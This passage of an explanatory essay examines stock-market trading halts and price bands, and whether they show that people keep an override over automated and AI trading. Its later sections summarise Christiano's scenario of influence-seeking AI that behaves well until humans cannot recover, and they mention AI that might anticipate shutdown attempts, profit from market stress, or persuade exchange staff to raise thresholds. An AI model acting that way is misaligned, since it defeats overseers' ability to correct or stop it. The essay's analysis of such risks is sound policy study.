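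Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak compared stocks that had the pause rule with stocks that did not, which was possible because the SEC introduced the first American pauses in stages. Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect either, according to Guillaumie and colleagues. Extreme price moves became rarer and smaller, partly because well-informed traders held back when a pause might trap them. This restraint may also make prices react too little to real news.

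Evidence for a magnet effect comes largely from Asian markets with daily price limits. In Taiwan, prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but only weakly near the lower one. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper. Another study found the effect in South Korea. A daily limit can keep investors from trading beyond a certain price until the next day, so it resembles the long closure in the model by Chen and colleagues, who report that their own data also support the model's predictions.

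Together, the studies suggest that the magnet effect depends on how long traders expect to be locked out. The effect is a serious risk for a rule that can end the day's trading, but probably a small one for a pause of a few minutes.

### Halts of the whole market

Researchers have thousands of single-stock pauses to study, but the United States has had market-wide halts on only five days. One unusual day can therefore change the findings about market-wide halts.

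The MWCB Working Group looked for a magnet effect in March 2020 and found none. On March 11, the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent before turning back, short of the 7 percent threshold. On March 16, its decline reached 12.18 percent after the first halt, short of the 13 percent threshold. The group reasoned that a strong magnet effect would have pulled the index to the thresholds on these days.

This evidence argues against a very strong magnet effect but cannot rule out a moderate one. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush in regular trading. March 18 was the only day the index fell slowly enough, over about two hours, for investors to see the halt coming. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, which has never triggered a halt. That threshold most resembles the halt in the model by Chen and colleagues.

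The group also argued that the halts had not driven traders away. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together had about as much volume as an ordinary opening auction in January. This is a lenient test because trading in SPY before the opening on the four days with halts was about five to nine times as heavy as in January, so the auctions might have been much larger without the halts.

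The group also compared how exchange-traded funds reopened on different exchanges. Some exchanges could extend the reopening auction if the price moved too far, but Nasdaq at that time could not. Funds whose auctions could be extended were less likely to be paused again in the next half hour. Nasdaq has since adopted extensions.

Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, asked whether it was "necessary to pause the market so frequently" during a shock to the real economy, according to MIT Sloan. The March 2020 halts were short, and there is little evidence that they caused harm or did much good.

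Research on earlier halts is just as divided. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study that found the New York halts of October 27, 1997, did not calm the market. The next morning, many investors did not re-enter limit orders that had expired the evening before, so the market had fewer bids and offers. But a study of market-wide halts in India found benefits that lasted up to three days.

China's failed rule of January 2016 has led researchers to study how a market-wide halt links stocks. In a model by Liu and Zeng, which Guillaumie and colleagues also describe, such a halt can spread a crash between unrelated companies. If shares in a few large banks fall, the index moves closer to the threshold for a halt. Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt may then sell their shares in a brewery too, even though nothing has happened to it. A pause in the bank shares alone would not give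 them this reason to sell.

A rush to sell fits what happened in China, but Guillaumie and colleagues call it only a possible explanation, and two closures are too few to test it.

### When only one venue stops

In the United States, an LULD pause stops trading in a stock on all venues. In Europe, each exchange sets its own halts, so trading in a stock can stop on its main exchange and continue on smaller venues. Subrahmanyam's theory predicts that traders will move to the venue that is still open. Guillaumie and colleagues tested this with thousands of cases of the same stock trading on several venues.

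Most traders did not move to smaller venues when the main exchange stopped trading. Those venues stayed open but nearly ran out of orders. Traders there cancelled more than twice as many orders as they entered, and the typical spread rose from 40 to 110 basis points. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" halt. Traders apparently did not want to buy or sell until the main exchange had set a new price.

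When a smaller venue halted trading, traders moved to the main exchange, where the number of new orders rose by 28 percent and spreads hardly changed. Traders seem to follow the venue that sets the price, in this case the main exchange, so a halt there affects every other venue.

When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading during the Flash Crash, brokers' programs probably sent orders to other venues. In Europe, traders seem to have chosen to wait or set their programs to wait. Where orders go during a halt depends as much on how traders and their programs respond as on the halt itself.

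Halts can also affect related products. In research on American pauses cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, Cui and Gozluklu found that volume and volatility spread to stocks that were still trading. One reason is that some firms buy one stock while selling a similar one, and if trading in either stops, they have to adjust their position in the other. Hautsch and Horvath found a different sign of disruption on Nasdaq, where a stock's price followed the rest of the market less closely after a pause.

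On October 7, 2016, the British pound dropped suddenly against the dollar during Asian trading hours. A pause in sterling futures may have made the fall worse in the spot market, where banks and trading firms exchange currencies directly. Firms that base their quotes on the futures price lose that reference when futures stop trading. They may then quote wider spreads or leave the market until futures reopen, as traders on Europe's smaller venues did when the main exchange halted a stock.

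The link is harder to establish for the pound. Futures trading stopped because the price was already moving sharply, and some firms would probably have stopped quoting anyway. Still, the episode suggests that pausing only one part of a market can do harm if it removes a price that others rely on, even though a similar pause seems to have helped in the Flash Crash.

Coordinated halts avoid this problem, but not all exchanges use them. In a 2016 survey by the World Federation of Exchanges and Goethe University Frankfurt, only six of the 15 responding exchanges that ran both share and derivatives markets coordinated halts between the two.

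### Other ways to trigger a halt

LULD combines price bands with pauses, and a simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) suggests why having both may help. Mizuta and Yagi simulated 1,000 traders and a stock worth 10,000, then turned some of the traders' orders into mistaken sales. With limits too loose to matter, the price fell by about 2,050.

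Mizuta and Yagi then tried a limit that blocked prices more than 100 below an earlier price, and a halt that stopped trading at the same point. When they used the price from 10,000 steps earlier, both rules cut the fall to about 315. When they used the price from 1,000 steps earlier, the price fell by 2,000 with the limit and 1,222 with the halt. The limit did worse because sell orders piled up at the lowest permitted price. The limit then moved down before those orders expired, and more piled up below them. Buyers had to fill all these orders before the price could rise.

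A pause with a reopening auction, as under LULD, could clear such a buildup of orders. But the simulation covers only mistaken orders in a single stock, and it doesn't let traders enter or cancel orders during a halt, although US markets do.

Sarah Draus and Mark Van Achter propose basing halts on signs of market stress instead of on price alone, because a price threshold cannot distinguish people who sell only for fear that others will sell first from people who urgently need cash. A halt can protect the first group from one another, but it hurts the second. In their model, a halt does the most good when few people need cash now but many are unsure whether they soon will.

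A measure of investors' fear might identify such moments better than a price does. An exchange could, for example, halt trading when an index of expected volatility passed a set level. One such index, the VSTOXX, covers large companies in the euro area and rose sharply in the week of the British referendum. A volatility rule might halt trading during a sudden plunge of 5 percent but not during an orderly fall of 8 percent over a day, whereas the current American rule would halt trading only during the 8 percent fall.

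A volatility trigger would have its own problems. Indices of expected volatility usually rely on option prices, which can become unreliable in a crash. Investors with borrowed money would still fear being locked in by a halt. If they sold as the index approached its threshold, their selling would make the market more volatile and bring the halt closer.

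## Do trading halts show that people keep an override?

Studies of volatility and spreads leave open whether people control trading programs, because a halt's effect on prices doesn't show whether people are in control. The rules adopted since 2010 provide evidence both for and against human control. On balance, they show that people can control very fast systems by deciding in advance what will stop them, but this has worked under conditions that are rare outside financial markets.

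### The case for human control

The argument has three premises:

1. Authorities changed the rules within weeks of the 2010 crash.
2. The new rules bind every automated trader.
3. The rules have lasted.

If people had lost control of automated trading, trading firms would probably have blocked the rules on trading halts, avoided them or weakened them over time.

The SEC approved the first single-stock pauses five weeks after the crash, before its staff had finished explaining what caused it. But the exchanges had proposed these rules themselves and needed investors to trust the market again, and nobody powerful objected. The speed of 2010 shows that a regulator can act quickly with the industry's help, but it is much weaker evidence that a regulator can impose rules the industry opposes. When the CFTC proposed direct duties for firms that trade futures by algorithm, the firms objected, and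 the regulator withdrew the proposal five years later.

It also mattered that most share prices recovered within the hour, because officials could then study the crash and write new rules for a market that still worked. New rules usually come after the first failure, so they are a poor defense against a failure that nobody can undo.

The claim that the rules bind everyone is better supported. A price band applies to an order whether a pension fund, a market maker or an AI model sent it, because the rule binds the trading venues. The SEC's order of August 2026 uses the same design at night, when every open venue must have procedures to keep both trades and displayed prices inside the bands. Venues can enforce the bands without understanding the code of the program that sent an order or relying on it to comply. But the rules restrict only trades, and they don't limit what a program does inside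 the bands. Most of Knight's unwanted trades would have gone through. Authorities leave firms to control much of what else their programs do.

The rules have also lasted, and officials have kept revising them. The exchanges filed the LULD plan in April 2011, and the SEC approved its 27th amendment in August 2026, an average of about one every seven months. Nearly 11,000 pauses in 2025 stopped firms that would rather have kept trading. But the rules may have lasted because they suit traders overall. A market maker also benefits when a pause prevents a sale at an absurd price, and firms earn more in a market that investors trust. The rules' survival is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the industry wanted them gone.

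### The case against it

People who doubt that halts show human control can point out that machines trigger them, that a halt doesn't find or fix a faulty program, and that automated trading has continued and is spreading to new trading hours.

The matching engine in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the E-mini on May 6, 2010, and the LULD pauses and market-wide thresholds work the same way. If control means making the decision at the time, people did not have it. But people chose to automate the decision because they knew they would be too slow, and they could have chosen otherwise. There is also little reason to think that people would have decided better, since Knight's staff had 45 minutes and made the fault worse.

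The point about the faulty program is harder to answer. The five-second pause changed the market, but the fund company's program went on selling by the same formula afterward. Defenders of halts can reply that a pause gives people time to find the fault, but someone still has to look for it. The rules leave this mostly to the firm that runs the program, and many of the kill switches that exchanges offer are optional. A firm that misreads its own systems, as Knight did, may not find the fault in a five-minute pause.

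The order of the SEC's recent decisions suggests a lack of caution. It approved trading for 23 hours a day in stages, in November 2024, February 2025 and April 2026, but approved price bands for the new hours only in August 2026, as a first phase that the exchanges will revise once they have data. Still, it approved the bands four months before night trading was due to start, and people who keep automated trading because it has made trading cheaper have not lost control of it.

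The market's dependence on trading programs is more worrying. The SEC can still suspend all trading, but no second group of market makers could replace the programs when trading resumed. The legal power to stop automated trading hasn't changed since 2010, but using it for more than a short time would be more disruptive now because programs do more of the trading.

### Deciding in advance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Flash Crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. Grossi recounts in a review of the book that about a trillion dollars of market value had vanished at the lowest point, and that prices steadied after the stop logic paused trading.

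Bostrom observed that simple programs can combine to produce effects nobody expected. He also noted that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the fund company's program did when heavy volume stopped being a sign of liquidity. But automation also helped to end the crash. The designers of the stop logic had foreseen that trouble could come faster than people could respond, so they made the stop work without human approval. Bostrom expects that people would also have to build safety functions into far more capable machines beforehand, because a human supervisor would be too slow.

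Whether a stop set in advance counts as an override depends on what people want an override for. It does let them stop a system that would otherwise continue, and it has some advantages over a decision made on the spot. The people who set it can think calmly and don't yet know who will gain, unlike the officials who chose which trades to cancel on the evening of the Flash Crash. If it works like the hard blocks that caught more than half of Citigroup's mistaken order, a trader under pressure also can't dismiss it.

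But people also want an override for situations that nobody foresaw, and a stop set in advance is little use there. The people who chose a 5 percent band had sudden price moves in mind. The band does nothing about a router that buys all morning at ordinary prices, and it does the wrong thing when a data feed shows a $627,000 share at $185. In both cases a person has to step in.

It is therefore better to call an automatic halt a form of control and reserve the word "override" for decisions people make during or after the event. That control belongs to the officials who wrote the rule and can rewrite it. If nobody could change the thresholds, the halts would still work, but they would follow the choices made in 2012 even if the people in charge today disagreed. The two kinds of control also support each other, since a five-minute pause gives people some chance of solving a problem that only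 machines could otherwise react to in time.

Overrides and automatic limits can also work against each other, because a person who can override a faulty program can usually override a good limit as well. London Metal Exchange staff did this when they disabled the nickel price bands in March 2022. Adding an override to an automatic limit makes a system safer only if the people who hold it are more likely to be right than the limit.

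### What makes a halt possible

Stock markets are unusually easy to stop, for five reasons.

Trading halts rely on harm showing up continuously in a single number, the price, and they hardly respond when it shows up elsewhere, as in the number of Knight's orders. They also rely on traders roughly agreeing on what price is normal. A large company's shares are seldom worth $25 one minute and $15 the next, but on August 24, 2015, many funds had no reliable recent price, and the price bands made matters worse.

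A trading halt works only if every order has to pass through a venue that can refuse it, and all the venues refuse orders together. When the NYSE alone slowed trading in 2010, brokers' programs could send orders elsewhere. Coordinating the venues takes a regulator with power over all of them. Even the United States meets this condition only in part, since stocks and futures have separate regulators.

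Finally, a trading halt does little harm. An investor who can't sell for five minutes still owns the shares and can sell them afterwards. A five-minute stop in the software that runs a power grid or a hospital's ventilators could do more harm than the fault it was meant to contain.

The crypto market is a useful test because it trades at similar speeds but meets fewer of these conditions. On Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies dropped within minutes. Many traders had borrowed heavily. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange's software sells the position before that happens. This forced sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down further and may set off another, much as stop-loss orders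 did in 2010. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders.

No trading halt applied across all exchanges. Each exchange followed its own rules, and most of the automatic limits were meant to protect the exchange from customers who could not pay their losses. When forced sales no longer covered those losses, some exchanges also closed other customers' profitable positions. The limits worked as designed, and the forced sales they triggered made the fall steeper.

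| Condition | US stocks | Crypto on October 10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One number shows the harm | Yes, the price | Yes, but it differed between exchanges |
| An agreed normal range | Price bands around a recent average | No common range |
| Venues that every order must pass through | Yes, under shared rules | Many venues around the world, with no shared rules |
| A regulator over the venues | The SEC | None with power over all of them |
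| A stop that costs little | Usually | Less certain, because borrowers could not reduce their positions |

The token USDe is designed to stay at one dollar, but it fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, while it remained close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own price to value the USDe that customers had pledged as collateral, so its software liquidated the positions of customers whose collateral was still sound. A price band based on several exchanges would have blocked most of those trades. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million. This was an override after the event, but it was voluntary and covered only Binance's own customers.

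A common halt would probably have done less for Bitcoin. Its fall began with real news of a tariff, which also took 2.7 percent off the S&P 500 that day, and a halt would not have removed the tariff. But it might have given borrowers time to add collateral before the software sold their positions.

The episode fits the view that shared venues and a common regulator matter. An exchange that halts trading alone risks losing customers to rivals, and crypto has no primary listing exchange whose price the others wait for. But one event can't show which of the missing conditions mattered most. Crypto exchanges could also agree on a common halt without a regulator if they thought it was in their interest.

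### Slow failures that no price shows

Some researchers who worry about AI expect people to lose control gradually, without anything that looks like a crash. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential two-part account in *What failure looks like* (2019).

The first part concerns machine learning, in which programs improve by trial and error against some measure of success. This works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce reported crimes, for example, but preventing crime is a different and harder goal. An investor may get richer on paper while having less real influence over what the money does. Christiano expects people to notice such gaps at first and respond with better measures and special restrictions, which work "for a while". Later, the systems become too complex for people to correct without other automated systems, which also optimize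 for easily measured goals. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while doing so brings them more influence, but stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many systems failing together. The final failure might begin with a war or a cyberattack and spread from one automated system to the next.

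In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back what they had delegated. Once they have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, the system is much more powerful than they are. They have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them from trying.

Successful trading halts may seem to show that people can keep an override over automated systems. US stock trading has been largely automated for well over a decade, and firms make a great deal of money from it, so one might expect any loss of control to appear there early. Instead, authorities added limits, tightened them and repaired them after failures.

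But the first part of Christiano's account also predicts that restrictions will work for a while, especially against harm that is fast and easy to measure. A fact helps to decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone sees a 30 percent chance that people will gradually lose control to AI. They think halts would have a 90 percent chance of working in 2026 if that is going to happen, and a 95 percent chance if it isn't. Learning that halts work should lower their estimate from 30 percent to about 29. These numbers are invented, but any pair of probabilities this close together would change the estimate about as little.

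Evidence of how well authorities deal with the slow effects of automated trading would be more informative. Firms spend heavily on a race for speed, though competition wipes out the gains, and more than half of US share volume now trades away from the exchanges that set public prices. No rule forces a stop when either the spending or the off-exchange share passes a threshold. The lack of such a rule fits Christiano's account somewhat better than the opposite view, but it also has an ordinary explanation: people disagree about how harmful these changes are.

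The CFTC's retreat on futures trading is just as hard to interpret. Christiano writes that the early stages of losing control would look much like corporate lobbying. He may be right, but his account is difficult to test because ordinary politics would produce the same evidence.

Trading halts are more relevant to the second part, in which failures spread from one automated system to another. The Flash Crash was a small example, and a simple rule interrupted it in Chicago. Christiano argues that any defense against influence-seeking systems depends on understanding more than they do, and fails once they can outthink it. A trading halt doesn't need that advantage, because the matching engine stops in response to a price, however clever the program that placed the order.

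Traders anticipate the thresholds for trading halts, and some may sell early because of them, but in the cases known since 2010 no trading program has tried to disable a halt. The programs had no access to the exchange's software and no goal that would have led them to seek it. The record therefore shows that simple limits hold against systems that adapt to them, but not that they would hold against a system that could break into the exchange or persuade its staff to raise the threshold.

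### What officials expect from AI traders

According to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, algorithms already did about 70 percent of US share trading, but funds that let AI choose their investments held less than $1 billion. Most firms the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI that traded without human oversight.

The IMF found signs that AI may speed up the market's response to news. It looked at share prices after the US Federal Reserve published its meeting minutes, which are long and hard to read. The price move in the first 45 seconds has been a better guide to the move after 15 minutes since the invention of the technique behind today's language models. The evidence is thin, with only 15 releases from before the invention and 15 from after.

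From this and other work, the IMF concluded that exchanges may need to change their circuit breaker settings, and warned that badly designed circuit breakers can make prices more volatile. Whether to widen or narrow the price bands is less obvious. If AI traders respond to real news faster than people do, more stocks will hit their bands when nothing is wrong, which is a reason to widen the bands. But if AI traders tend to sell together during a panic, narrower bands may be safer.

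The safeguards inside firms could also make a disruption worse. Many trading programs reduce their positions or switch off when prices move in unfamiliar ways. This protects each firm, but the IMF points out that if many programs stop at once, their bids and offers disappear together. People would then have to handle an enormous number of trades themselves.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that an AI model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress and start to act in ways that make stress more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it. Such a model might also find a way to profit from halts. The Bank responded mainly by monitoring how firms use AI. In a 2024 survey it cites, 55 percent of the AI applications at British financial firms made some decisions automatically, but only 2 percent worked fully on their own.

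Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect AI to calm markets on most days but make rare crises worse. They expect AI traders to buy what others sell when a shock looks harmless, but to race to sell first when it looks dangerous, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. If this is right, a long quiet period would be poor evidence that the existing halts are adequate. The argument is theoretical and depends on AI traders reaching similar conclusions. In laboratory experiments, language models have relied more on their own information than people do, though instructions to maximize profit could make them follow one another.

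### Proposals for stopping AI agents

By 2026, officials had begun to ask whether AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, need their own stop mechanisms. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) lists circuit breakers, insider trading and disclosure as three areas of market regulation that authorities should examine because of AI. A summary of the same work, World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk*, mentions "enhancing circuit breakers" and calls a loss of human control hypothetical for now.

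The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Bank denied this, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

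In June, the Bank's deputy governor raised the possibility of a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The idea was still a research question, not a plan. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden also said that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

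Some of that research has begun in *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe AI agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. The experiments should help show which features of an agent lead it to copy others. A simulation could also test a trading halt before real money depends on it. Before China's 2016 halt rule took effect, nobody had tested it on anything like the market in which it failed.

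The economist Danielsson (2025) makes the most direct criticism in *AI and financial stability*. A circuit breaker suspends trading, but a bank can't simply turn off an AI system that it uses for many tasks, because other systems depend on it. Turning it off might cause more disruption than leaving it on. The problem may also come from how several firms' systems interact, and an AI system might anticipate a shutdown attempt and adapt.

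The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts among members of a panel of firms and academics that advises the British authorities. One working group suggested that firms set circuit breakers in advance for their riskiest uses of AI. In another, members worried that AI agents might act too fast for such controls, and gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. Some asked whether AI traders were a new danger compared with older algorithms. Others answered that AI is less predictable because it may respond differently to the same situation.

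The strength of these criticisms depends on how AI agents are used. When they trade shares, the existing halts still meet the same conditions. The venue can refuse an agent's order without knowing what kind of program sent it, and a short pause still costs little. When an agent runs payments or approves loans, no single number shows the harm within seconds, and stopping may be expensive.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people will be too slow in an AI-driven crisis, but propose a different automatic response. Central banks would promise beforehand to lend when market indicators reached set levels, with no human decision at the time. Danielsson adds that such a promise can work before any lending takes place. If trading programs take into account that help will arrive once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they gain nothing from strategies that pay off only if prices fall further.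 But firms might take more risk because they expect a rescue, or push prices to the trigger on purpose.

To stop only faulty AI models, as Breeden suggests, an exchange would have to know which orders come from AI and which of those models are faulty. Ordinary halts don't require this information. South Korea's sidecar comes closest today, since it suspends program sell orders in a sharp fall, or program buy orders in a sharp rise, while other orders continue. But it reacts to the price of a futures contract, so it delays orders from sound programs as well as faulty ones.
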